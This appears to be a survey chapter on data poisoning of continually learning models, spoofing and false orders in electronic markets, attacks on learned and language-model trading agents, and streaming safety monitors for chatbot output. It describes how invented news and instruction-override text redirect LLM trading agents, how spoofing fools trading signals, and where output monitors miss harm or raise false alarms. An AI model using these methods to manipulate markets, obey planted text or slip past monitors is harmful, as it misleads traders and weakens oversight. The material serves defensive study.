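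Wu and colleagues use trusted data differently, by mixing the averages from training into those of the current batch. If both have equal weight and the training average is 3, the poisoned average in the example falls from 22 to 12.5. But the network then also corrects for only half of a real change in lighting. They found the best protection by combining such measures with a model trained on altered images.

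A test of overall accuracy will miss an attack on a few selected inputs. Earlier targeted attacks tended to also change the predictions for similar, benign inputs, so the attacker's chosen label appeared suspiciously often. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that affects only inputs carrying a particular mark and keeps the overall mix of predictions normal. Nguyen reports that it withstands existing defences.

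### A limit on attackers who react to the model

The guarantee by Kumar and colleagues for speech and motion sensors depends on a short memory, but one data point can affect a model that keeps learning for a long time. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derive a certificate, or proven limit on the damage, for such models. It covers an attacker who watches every update and chooses each poisoned point accordingly. As far as they know, all earlier certificates covered only attackers who poison a dataset in advance.

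The proof assigns a score to every possible state of the model. For each state, it adds the current loss to the expected change in the score at the next update. If this sum is at most some number B for every state and every point the attacker could choose, the long-run average loss is also at most B. This is because the changes in the score add up to its last value minus its first, which becomes negligible when divided by a large number of updates.

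The running average is a simple example if the attacker's points must lie between −1 and 1. The attacker sends one point in ten, the honest points lie at zero, and the loss is the position c of the average. Let the score be 20c. On average, an update changes c by at most 0.05 × (0.1 − c), and therefore changes the score by at most 0.1 − c. Adding the loss c to this bound gives 0.1 for every state, so the long-run average of c cannot exceed 0.1, however the attacker reacts.

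This limit holds only if the permitted range is fixed. If the range moves with the average, as in the monitor at the start, an attacker who controls most of the points can push the average as far as they like. Bose and colleagues assume that every point has the same fixed probability of being poisoned, which excludes an attacker who holds back poisoned points to send them in a short burst. They also assume that the honest data comes from a distribution that doesn't change. The certificate therefore doesn't cover drift, without which a model would eventually have little reason to keep learning.

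Good scores are hard to find for complicated models. Bose and colleagues found them for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes, such as the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 1% to 5% of the points poisoned. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the certificate's upper limit. They also used the certificate to choose the learning rate and how strongly each update pulls the parameters towards zero. This pull makes the effect of old poisoned data fade faster. They also applied the method to a linear model that rates the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers. They leave deep networks to future work.

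### Tests on network traffic

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested poisoning on five classifiers that update on records as they arrive. Security systems might use such classifiers to recognize attacks in the traffic of internet-connected devices. One attack gave some training records wrong labels. The defence, a form of adversarial training, adds an extra sample altered by the same kind of attack to each training batch. The table gives the accuracy for different shares of wrong labels.

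| Classifier | 0% wrong | 40% wrong | 0% wrong, with defence | 40% wrong, with defence | 100% wrong, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 42.9% | 29.6% | 54.3% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 90.6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 12.3% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 70.3% |

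Without the defence, the two Hoeffding trees had probably learned nothing that poisoning could damage, which would explain why they seem immune to 40% wrong labels. If 94.2% of the records have the same label, a program that gives every record that label will have an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision, averaged over the labels in proportion to their frequency, of 0.942 squared, or 0.887. Both trees have a reported precision of 0.888, with and without poisoning, which is the same within rounding.

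In most cases the defence did more harm than the attack. With 40% of labels wrong, it helped only Leveraging Bagging, and without any attack it ruined three of the five classifiers. Nwokoye and colleagues call Streaming Random Patches the most robust defended model because it performed so well when every label was wrong, but its accuracy was only 11.2% when every label was right. A likely explanation is that the defence adds wrongly labelled samples even when there is no attack. If there are only two labels, as the figures suggest, changing a wrong label makes it right, so the added samples are all correct only when the attacker has changed every label.

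A different attack left the labels unchanged and added noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. It did less damage overall. With 40% of the records altered, Leveraging Bagging fell from 89.4% to 60.7%, and here the defence restored it to 90.4%. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and statistical significance tests to future work, so small differences between the classifiers mean little.

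The experiments also included drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a model's pattern of errors changes. The most sensitive detector raised no alarms for Leveraging Bagging on clean data and 15 when 40% of the labels were wrong. But it raised 13 alarms for the Hoeffding Tree in both cases, and its alarms for Adaptive Random Forest fell from 13 to 3. An operator could not have told from the number of alarms whether somebody was poisoning the data.

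Nwokoye and colleagues report that no alarm coincided with a wrongly labelled record. This can't be a fair measure of detection, because when every label is wrong, any alarm raised on a training record must coincide with a wrong label. The detectors were presumably monitoring other data, such as the model's predictions on a separate test set.

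## False orders in electronic markets and the trading pauses that answer them

An attacker can feed false data to a trading program without access to the program or its data feed. Anyone with a trading account can place an order, and the exchange passes it on to every program that follows the market.

An exchange keeps unfilled orders in a list called the order book. A limit order offers to buy at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above one, and stays in the book until another order matches it or the trader cancels it. The highest buying price is the best bid, the lowest selling price is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks. Trading programs read the book because the quantities on each side give some indication of where the price will go next.

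### How a false order flips a signal

In this small book, one tick is a cent.

| Price | Shares in buy orders | Shares in sell orders | Sell orders after a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | 400 | 2,400 |
| $10.02 | | 300 | 300 |
| $10.01 | | 200 | 200 |
| $10.00 | 300 | | |
| $9.99 | 400 | | |
| $9.98 | 500 | | |

A common signal is the imbalance, (B − A)/(B + A), where B is the number of shares in buy orders and A the number in sell orders. With buy orders for 1,200 shares and sell orders for 900, the imbalance is (1,200 − 900)/2,100 = 0.14, a slight sign of demand. A trader who wants to buy cheaply then adds an order to sell 2,000 shares at $10.03, and the imbalance falls to −0.41.

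*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which other traders follow a simple rule and lower their quotes by two ticks when the imbalance between buy and sell orders falls below −0.4. A trader who triggers this drop with a large sell order can buy 200 shares at $9.99 instead of $10.01, saving $4, and cancel the large order. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them is called spoofing, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made illegal in the United States.

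Spoofing is an integrity attack with an unusual risk for the attacker. Until the trader cancels the false order, anyone can accept it, and the trader would then have to sell 2,000 shares. Fabre and Challet (2025) point out in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* that spoofers therefore rarely use the best price. Spoofers instead place their orders deeper in the book, where execution is less likely. In the example, an imbalance calculated only from the best bid and ask would stay at 0.2, so the false order would affect only programs that also use orders at other prices.

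The two-cent drop exaggerates the likely effect. Nandi and colleagues measured how well the imbalance predicted prices one second later for five Nasdaq shares on one day in 2012. For Microsoft, a one-unit change in the imbalance was associated with a price change of 0.48 half-spreads. For Apple, Amazon and Google, whose spreads were many ticks wide, the figure was at most 0.03. If false orders affect prices as much as real ones do, the false order in the example would lower the price of a share like Microsoft by about 0.13 cents. A spoofer therefore has to trade large quantities or repeat the trick many times.

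### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff at two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the executive summary. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

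Worries about European debt had already made traders cautious. By 2:30 pm New York time, the buy orders in the E-mini's book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts had taken the company more than five hours.

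High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long, bought some of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by 3%. With few other buyers left, they began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total trading volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

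The fund's program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. About 55,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds. Nine percent of that is roughly 5,000, or 25 times what the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

Buy orders in the book fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts, according to the exchange's testimony (Duffy, 2010). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

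The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the fall by itself, and the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much.

Many firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but because many did it at once, some individual shares were then left with almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading after a large fall, did not trigger, according to the passages in Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

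As far as outsiders can tell, most of the programs involved were not learned models. The fund's program followed a fixed rule about volume. The high-frequency firms keep their algorithms secret, but limits on holdings and automatic stops do not require machine learning.

### How much Navinder Sarao contributed

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the E-mini for over five years. He had modified an off-the-shelf trading platform to keep four to six very large sell orders in the book, at least three or four price levels above the best ask. The program moved these orders whenever the price moved.

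Sarao later admitted the charges, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). On the day of the crash, his program ran for over 4 hours and 25 minutes and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, about five times a second, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had spent four months in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

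Sarao's role in the crash was still disputed at his sentencing, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. The regulators' 2010 report had not blamed manipulation, according to a New York Times article quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The CFTC later argued that Sarao's orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which had helped drive buyers away. It submitted a supporting declaration by Terence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley (filing summarized in Lofchie, *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*).

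In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. They found little or no relationship between imbalances deep in the book and later prices, and thought the fund's sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash. But they could not rule out that some programs were watching for deep imbalances and had helped drive other traders away.

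Evidence from other markets is mixed on how an order's distance from the best price affects its influence. In a second simulated market, Nandi and colleagues found that false orders one tick from the best price moved the price by 0.11 half-spreads within a second, while the same quantity five ticks away had no measurable effect. After five seconds, the near orders had moved the price by 0.49 half-spreads and the distant ones by 0.16. Fabre and Challet cite a model, fitted to market data, in which orders far from the best price can have more influence than closer ones.

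Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 pm New York time, about a minute before the steep fall began, so they are less likely to have caused it directly. Any contribution must have come from discouraging buyers earlier. His admission that he manipulated prices that day does not establish that the crash depended on him.

### False orders against price-prediction networks

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an optimizer could find false orders that mislead learned models. It used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. Each model received one minute of data, with one value every 0.01 s. Each value was the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. The model predicted whether this average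 would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Even profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

The attacker could add orders at those twenty prices. In the first test, the attacker knew the model and the whole minute of data in advance. The attack lowered a multi-layer network's accuracy on Ford shares from 36.6% to 7.2%. The false orders made up 0.4% of the shares in the book and required about $24,000 of capital. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. An attack cost less than a dollar on average, before fees, because few orders executed and prices rose about as often as they fell. The attack was much weaker on Nvidia because its shares cost about 20 times as much as Ford's, which limited the attacker to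 coarse changes.

A real attacker cannot see the rest of the minute, so Goldblum and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, here fixed schedules of false orders. They computed one schedule on a linear model and one on the multi-layer network, then tested both on all three models for Ford. The table shows how often a schedule changed a correct prediction into the one the attacker wanted.

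| Model under attack | Schedule computed on the linear model | Schedule computed on the multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Multi-layer network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent network | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The schedules of false orders added only about 1% to the shares in the order book. A schedule meant to suggest a falling price placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, a pattern that resembles human spoofing. The recurrent network had seemed robust in the first test but was the easiest to fool with orders computed for another model. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that it had seemed robust because its gradients are a poor guide for an attacker.

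The transfer between models is less impressive than transfer to a rival firm's model would be, because all three models learned from the same days of trading in the same share. The order books were also recordings, so other traders could not react. Goldblum and colleagues measured wrong predictions rather than trading profits, so they did not show that an attacker would make money. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) also reports that universal perturbations can control trading programs, but its attacker alters the data stream itself.

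### Learned traders as manipulators and victims

A program can also learn to manipulate prices with real trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which every purchase permanently raises the price and every sale permanently lowers it. The change is proportional to the order size raised to the power of 0.1, so an order 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far. A trader can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything in a few large orders, which push it down much less. Large orders get a worse price, which limits the profit. By the paper's formula, a trader who buys at one constant speed and sells at another does best by buying for 17 or 18 of the 21 time steps and selling in the rest.

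Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a program by reinforcement learning, in which it tried out actions and was rewarded according to its profit. At moderate volatility, it learned to manipulate the market profitably without being told how orders affect prices, and it did better than a conventional method that assumed the correct formula but had to estimate the numbers in it. At low volatility the conventional method did better, and at high volatility both failed. However, the program had to start and finish with no shares, so manipulation was the only way to make a profit. The results don't show how often a program would learn to manipulate if ordinary trading were also profitable.

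Nandi and colleagues gave ordinary trading tasks to two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 1,680 simulated sessions, neither model triggered a spoofing alert. The only alerts were for self-matches, in which an account trades with itself. The researchers also asked Sonnet to design spoofing schedules that would escape detection, and it refused in all 240 rounds. Two simple search methods did find such schedules, so an attacker doesn't need a cooperative language model.

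Trading agents that read the news are exposed to false reports as well as false orders. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this in about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares, with a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini as the reference. Invented news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, and text that tried to override its instructions did so 14% of the time. The 62% includes any change in the number of shares, so not every changed decision reversed a trade. Two 30-word reports changed the decision on all 15 shares. Removing a named source or a tag such as "BREAKING" could lower a report's success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same.

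Larger models gave only partial protection. Attacks using invented facts still succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was no better. They succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated, but 9% of the time in a hierarchy where one agent combined the others' reports. Wang and Saxena warn that many agents reading the same feed could make the same trade at once. Markets have reacted to false news before. In 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

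### Order limits, price bands and kill switches

Brokers and exchanges can check orders before accepting them and refuse those that exceed a limit. A trader can evade a limit on the size of each order by placing six orders for ten lots (units of trading) instead of one for 60. Nandi and colleagues therefore added a cap on an account's total orders on each side of the book. Once their system has accepted 20 orders from a trader within half an hour, it also refuses new ones if the trader's cancellations exceed 90% of the number accepted.

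The effect of a limit on cancellations depends on whether changing an order counts as cancelling it. Sarao's program mostly changed existing orders, so a rule that ignored changes would have missed nearly all of its activity.

The next table shows what the limits cost Sonnet as a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell. The reminder was one sentence about proper conduct.

| Set-up in the TradeGauntlet test | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
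|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Limits | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Reminder only | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Reminder and limits | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The absence of alerts is weak evidence about Sonnet's conduct, because the limits block every self-match before it happens. Over both versions of the prompt, the limits reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%. Most of that reduction was unrelated to the alerts, since 63 of the 89 rejected orders broke a limit on the number of price levels and only 16 would have been self-matches. The reminder removed most of Sonnet's alerts without clearly reducing its trading. Haiku rarely had alerts, and the reminder only made it trade less.

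Price bands reject trades too far from a recent price and would have blocked the one-penny trades of 2010. Since 2013, American exchanges have used bands around each share's average price over the preceding five minutes. Such a band moves with the average, so it can miss a slow price movement, just as an attacker can gradually shift the running-average monitor. It also does not stop spoofing that shifts a price by a fraction of a cent.

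A kill switch stops a trading program and cancels its open orders. It mainly protects a firm from its own errors, and only if someone uses it in time. In August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes while a faulty program kept sending orders. A kill switch can't stop other people's false orders and can only take the victim out of the market. When many firms withdraw together, prices can collapse, as some did in May 2010.

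Surveillance after the fact can be slow. The CME told Sarao in writing on the day of the crash that traders must enter orders in good faith, according to Treasury & Risk (2015). The CFTC alleged that he was still spoofing in April 2015 and had used his program on over 400 trading days.

Automated detection could be faster but raises many false alarms. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network, small enough to run live, to predict prices one second ahead. They used it to calculate whether a spoofer could expect to profit from each new order on a cryptocurrency exchange, and found that this was true of 31% of large orders. An honest trader might place the same orders, so the result doesn't mean that 31% were false. In the TradeGauntlet tests, a learned detector caught all 2,400 sessions with spoofing schedules found by search, but it also flagged 15% of a legitimate large market maker's sessions.

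### Stopping the market

An exchange can pause a market because no trade happens until its computer matches two orders. If the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds, traders can check their data and cancel mistaken orders while their holdings stay unchanged. By contrast, a self-driving car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in five seconds unless it brakes, so its software has to act before the uncertainty is resolved.

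A pause also has drawbacks. Traders cannot sell what they hold, and related markets may stay open, as the share markets did during the E-mini's pause. An attacker might also trigger a pause deliberately when the order book holds few orders. The 1,100 contracts sold just before the 2010 pause were worth about $60 million, which is small compared with the fund's $4.1 billion sale.

According to the regulators' report, selling pressure eased and buyers returned during those five seconds. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the recovery. Since about the start of the crash, published reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones.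 The labelling began shortly after the pause, so the two explanations are hard to separate, and Aldrich and colleagues call theirs preliminary.

A pause that traders can see coming may also speed up a fall in price. If trading stops after a 5% drop and the price is already down 4.5%, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to sell immediately. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) uses a theoretical model to show how this "magnet effect" can make price movements larger.

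China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new rule paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first pause. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

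Studies of many individual shares have had mixed results. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, where panic selling would appear. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where prices close to a limit tended to reverse. Reaching a limit on the Spanish exchange starts a short auction, so a trader who waits loses only a few minutes of trading, whereas a trader in China who waited could lose the rest of the day.

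## Checking a language model's answer while it is being written

A chat service could pause an answer much as an exchange pauses trading, since no text reaches the user until the service sends it. But most services send each piece of text as soon as the language model produces it, so that the user does not have to wait for the whole answer. A language model writes one token at a time, each a short word or part of a longer one. In one of the tests below, a model took 19.3 s to write 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words.

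A safety check on the finished answer therefore comes after the user has read part of it. A check during the writing, called partial detection or a streaming guardrail, can stop a harmful answer early, but it has to judge text whose meaning is still incomplete. Suppose a chatbot writes this sentence:

"Tell your grandmother that the bank needs her password immediately and you will sound exactly like the scammers she fears."

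After ten words, this looks like an instruction for fraud. After twenty, it is a warning against fraud. A monitor that acts at the tenth word will stop a harmless answer. The reverse can also happen:

"Most grandmothers will not tell their bank password to strangers, so claim to be a grandson when you call one."

The first ten words are a sensible observation, and the advice to deceive someone begins only after them. If the service shows each word as soon as it is generated, the user has read most of the sentence before any monitor has enough evidence to justify stopping it. As in Wald's sequential test, waiting brings better evidence, but here the user keeps reading the text in the meantime.

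In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to judge complete answers, then tested it on unfinished ones. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of safe answers when it judged them whole. When it judged them after every token, it wrongly stopped 36.8% of the safe ones, even though it needed ten high-scoring tokens to stop an answer.

### Judging every token

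Li, Sheng and colleagues' own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from unfinished text. Its training data, FineHarm, contain about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs, with a label for every word. A language model first marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not words such as "of" and "and". This crude method would label "grandmothers" and "password" in the second grandmother sentence as harmful, although nothing is wrong with the sentence up to that point.

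During training, the monitor also learns from a verdict on the whole answer. A second scorer, which uses the model's internal values at the last token, estimates the probability h that the complete answer is harmful. A consistency rule requires that if the whole answer is harmful, at least one token must be harmful too. If m is the highest score of any single token, the rule holds with probability

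1 − h + h · m,

and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of this number. If h is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, the probability is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. This encourages the token scorer to react to words that tend to come before a harmful ending. After training, the developers remove the second scorer, because a live monitor cannot wait for the last token.

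The rule does not penalize false alarms. If the whole answer is safe, h is close to zero and the penalty stays close to zero however high the token scores are, so the monitor learns to avoid false alarms only from the word labels. This fits the results for the largest version, which caught 97.2% of harmful answers with the rule and 92.4% without it, but also stopped 2.3% of safe answers instead of 0.7%.

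The monitor stops an answer once it has scored a set number of tokens as harmful, four in the main test. Raising this number from one to ten increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The rule is similar to a persistence filter, except that the harmful tokens don't have to be consecutive and the count never returns to zero, so long answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly scored one token in a thousand as harmful, and these mistakes were independent, a safe answer of 1,000 tokens would reach a count of four about 2% of the time, and one of 3,000 tokens about 35% of the time.

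On average, the monitor flagged a harmful answer after reading the first 18% of it. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their text and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words, enough for the first steps of a set of instructions. Li, Sheng and colleagues don't report the delay per token. The test answers come from the same collection as the training answers, so the monitor may do worse on other text.

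### Holding back one sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check whole sentences and keep each one hidden until it has passed:

1. The language model writes its first sentence into a buffer that the user cannot see.
2. While the model writes the second sentence, SentGuard checks the first one together with the user's question.
3. If the sentence passes, the service shows it, and SentGuard checks the text up to the end of the second sentence while the model writes the third.
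4. If a sentence fails, the service stops the model and never shows that sentence.

SentGuard would receive each grandmother sentence whole, so the problem described above would not arise in either. It can still arise between sentences, when an answer quotes a scammer in one sentence and condemns him in the next.

SentGuard is a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 62,000 full and partial conversations. Many of the partial ones end close to the first harmful sentence. Training on partial answers as well as complete ones raised the share of harmful answers SentGuard caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public test collection.

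Across five collections, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% between collections. Because SentGuard also receives the user's question, some of the earliest alarms may be based more on the question than on the answer.

When the alarm came, the language model had written 5% to 27% of the harmful answer, depending on the collection. The user would have seen less, because the sentence that failed the check stays in the buffer. The first alarm came at sentence 1.72 on average, so the service would have shown about 0.7 sentences.

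The buffer also hides most of the time that the checks take. SentGuard checks each piece while the language model writes the next one, so only the last check adds to the total time. In Yu and colleagues' test, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 ms. The checks therefore added about 36 ms per answer, or 0.2 ms per token, compared with 576 ms per answer if the model had to wait for every check. This works as long as the model needs more than 36 ms to write ten tokens. At 320 tokens a second it needed only 31 ms, and the added time rose to 102.5 ms. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying stored answers at fixed speeds, so the figures don't reflect how delays vary on a busy service.

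They also leave out the wait for the first sentence, during which the user sees nothing. At 20 tokens a second, a ten-token sentence takes half a second to write and a 40-token sentence takes two seconds.

### Reading the model's internal state

The Streaming Content Monitor and SentGuard are separate language models that process the text a second time. The model that writes the answer has already computed thousands of internal values for every token, and some of these carry information about whether the text is harmful. A small network attached to that model can use these values to detect harmful text with little extra computation. Such a monitor needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model usually cannot add one.

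Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attach a network with 20 million parameters that keeps a running memory of the risk so far. For each token, it computes a candidate for the new memory and mixes it with the old one:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate.

The network computes a separate z, between 0 and 1, for each token. If the memory were a single number, 0.1, and the candidate were 0.9, a z of 0.1 would raise the memory to 0.18 and a z of 0.8 would raise it to 0.74. Kelp can therefore react strongly to a clear sign of harm and weakly to an ambiguous word. The actual memory consists of many numbers, and a final step calculates the risk from them.

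Kelp's training data label whole answers but not individual tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore train the network to treat the first ten tokens as safe and to give the last ten the label of the whole answer. In between, they penalize it for changing its risk estimate often and for lowering the estimate once it has risen. Without these rules, the network scored an F1 of 0.84 on complete answers to one set of prompts, but only 0.51 when it checked answers as they were written and any single token could stop them. With the rules, it scored 0.85 and 0.83.

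On a second set of prompts, Kelp's F1 with token-by-token stopping was 0.92. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show which is more common. A score of 0.83 corresponds to about 40 errors in total for every 100 harmful answers caught, and a score of 0.92 to about 16. Kelp added 0.42 ms per token, which made a 1,024-token answer take 1.9% longer to write.

Li, Wu and colleagues also report that Kelp reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, with almost no loss in general helpfulness. They replaced every flagged answer with a standard refusal, so the 2.0% reflects what users would see only if the service held back the text written before the alarm.

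A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Monitors usually read values from the same layers for every token, although the most useful layers may differ. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects four layers separately for each token. It also tries to learn where the harm in an answer begins. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer is labelled harmful (1). In later rounds, the labels gradually shift towards the places where ADTGuard's own risk estimate rose in the previous round. In one harmful training answer, the average label for the first quarter fell from 1.00 to 0.06 over five rounds.

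Wei and colleagues tested the effect on 467 safe and 533 harmful answers. With the original labels throughout, ADTGuard stopped 137 safe answers and missed 10 harmful ones. The shifting labels reduced the false alarms to 38 (8.1% of safe answers) but raised the misses to 31 (5.8% of harmful answers).

ADTGuard checks each token before releasing it, which adds 2.33 ms per token, or 12.4% of the total time. The user never sees the token that triggers the alarm but has already seen all the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues point out that their score treats an alarm at the last token as just as successful as one at the first, so it doesn't measure how much text reaches the user before the alarm.

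| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers stopped | Added delay per token | Text written before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.2% | 2.3% | Not given | 18% |
| SentGuard | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.4% | 0.2 ms, plus the wait for the first sentence | 5% to 27%, partly hidden from the user |
| Kelp | F1 of 0.83 and 0.92 | Counted in F1 | 0.42 ms | Not measured by F1 |
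| ADTGuard | 94.2% | 8.1% | 2.33 ms | Not measured by its score |

The rows can't be read as a ranking, because each team used different answers and different computers. Kelp's developers reported an F1 of 0.83 on the first set of prompts, but Wei and colleagues got 0.60 when they ran Kelp themselves. They had attached it to the basic version of the language model, while Kelp's developers had used the version trained to follow instructions. ADTGuard scored 0.86 on the same set, which is 26 points above the re-run but less than 3 points above the developers' score.

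Wei and colleagues also compared ADTGuard with SentGuard, after training SentGuard further on complete answers. On two collections, they made SentGuard check the text every ten tokens, and it scored 0.83 and 0.75, compared with ADTGuard's 0.94 and 0.86. On three other collections, SentGuard checked whole sentences, as intended, and came within two points of ADTGuard on two of them and beat it on the third. This pattern is consistent with a monitor judging finished sentences better than arbitrary fragments, although the collections differ in other ways too.

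### Predicting the rest of the answer

In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute both false alarms and missed harmful answers to the fact that the rest of the text has not been written yet. A monitor may stop an answer at the word "overdose" although the passage is about preventing one. It may also miss a harmful answer whose words look harmless one by one.

Wang and colleagues address this by adding a second, slower check. The fast monitor still scores every token. When it flags the text, a verifier built from the same small model predicts in outline how the answer will continue, reasons about the text and this prediction together, and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The service stops the answer only if both the monitor and the verifier classify it as unsafe. They also train the fast monitor further so that it misses fewer attacks.

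They tested the system on GPT-4o's answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous and to attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. The table gives averages over four collections of each.

| Set-up in the FreoStream test | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original fast monitor | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| With further training only | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| With prediction only | 7.1% | 17.1% |
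| With both | 7.2% | 12.5% |

Prediction removed about three quarters of the needless refusals. It did not reduce the misses, because the verifier runs only after the fast monitor has raised an alarm. These results support the first half of the diagnosis, but they don't show that predicting the future text would help a monitor catch what it now misses.

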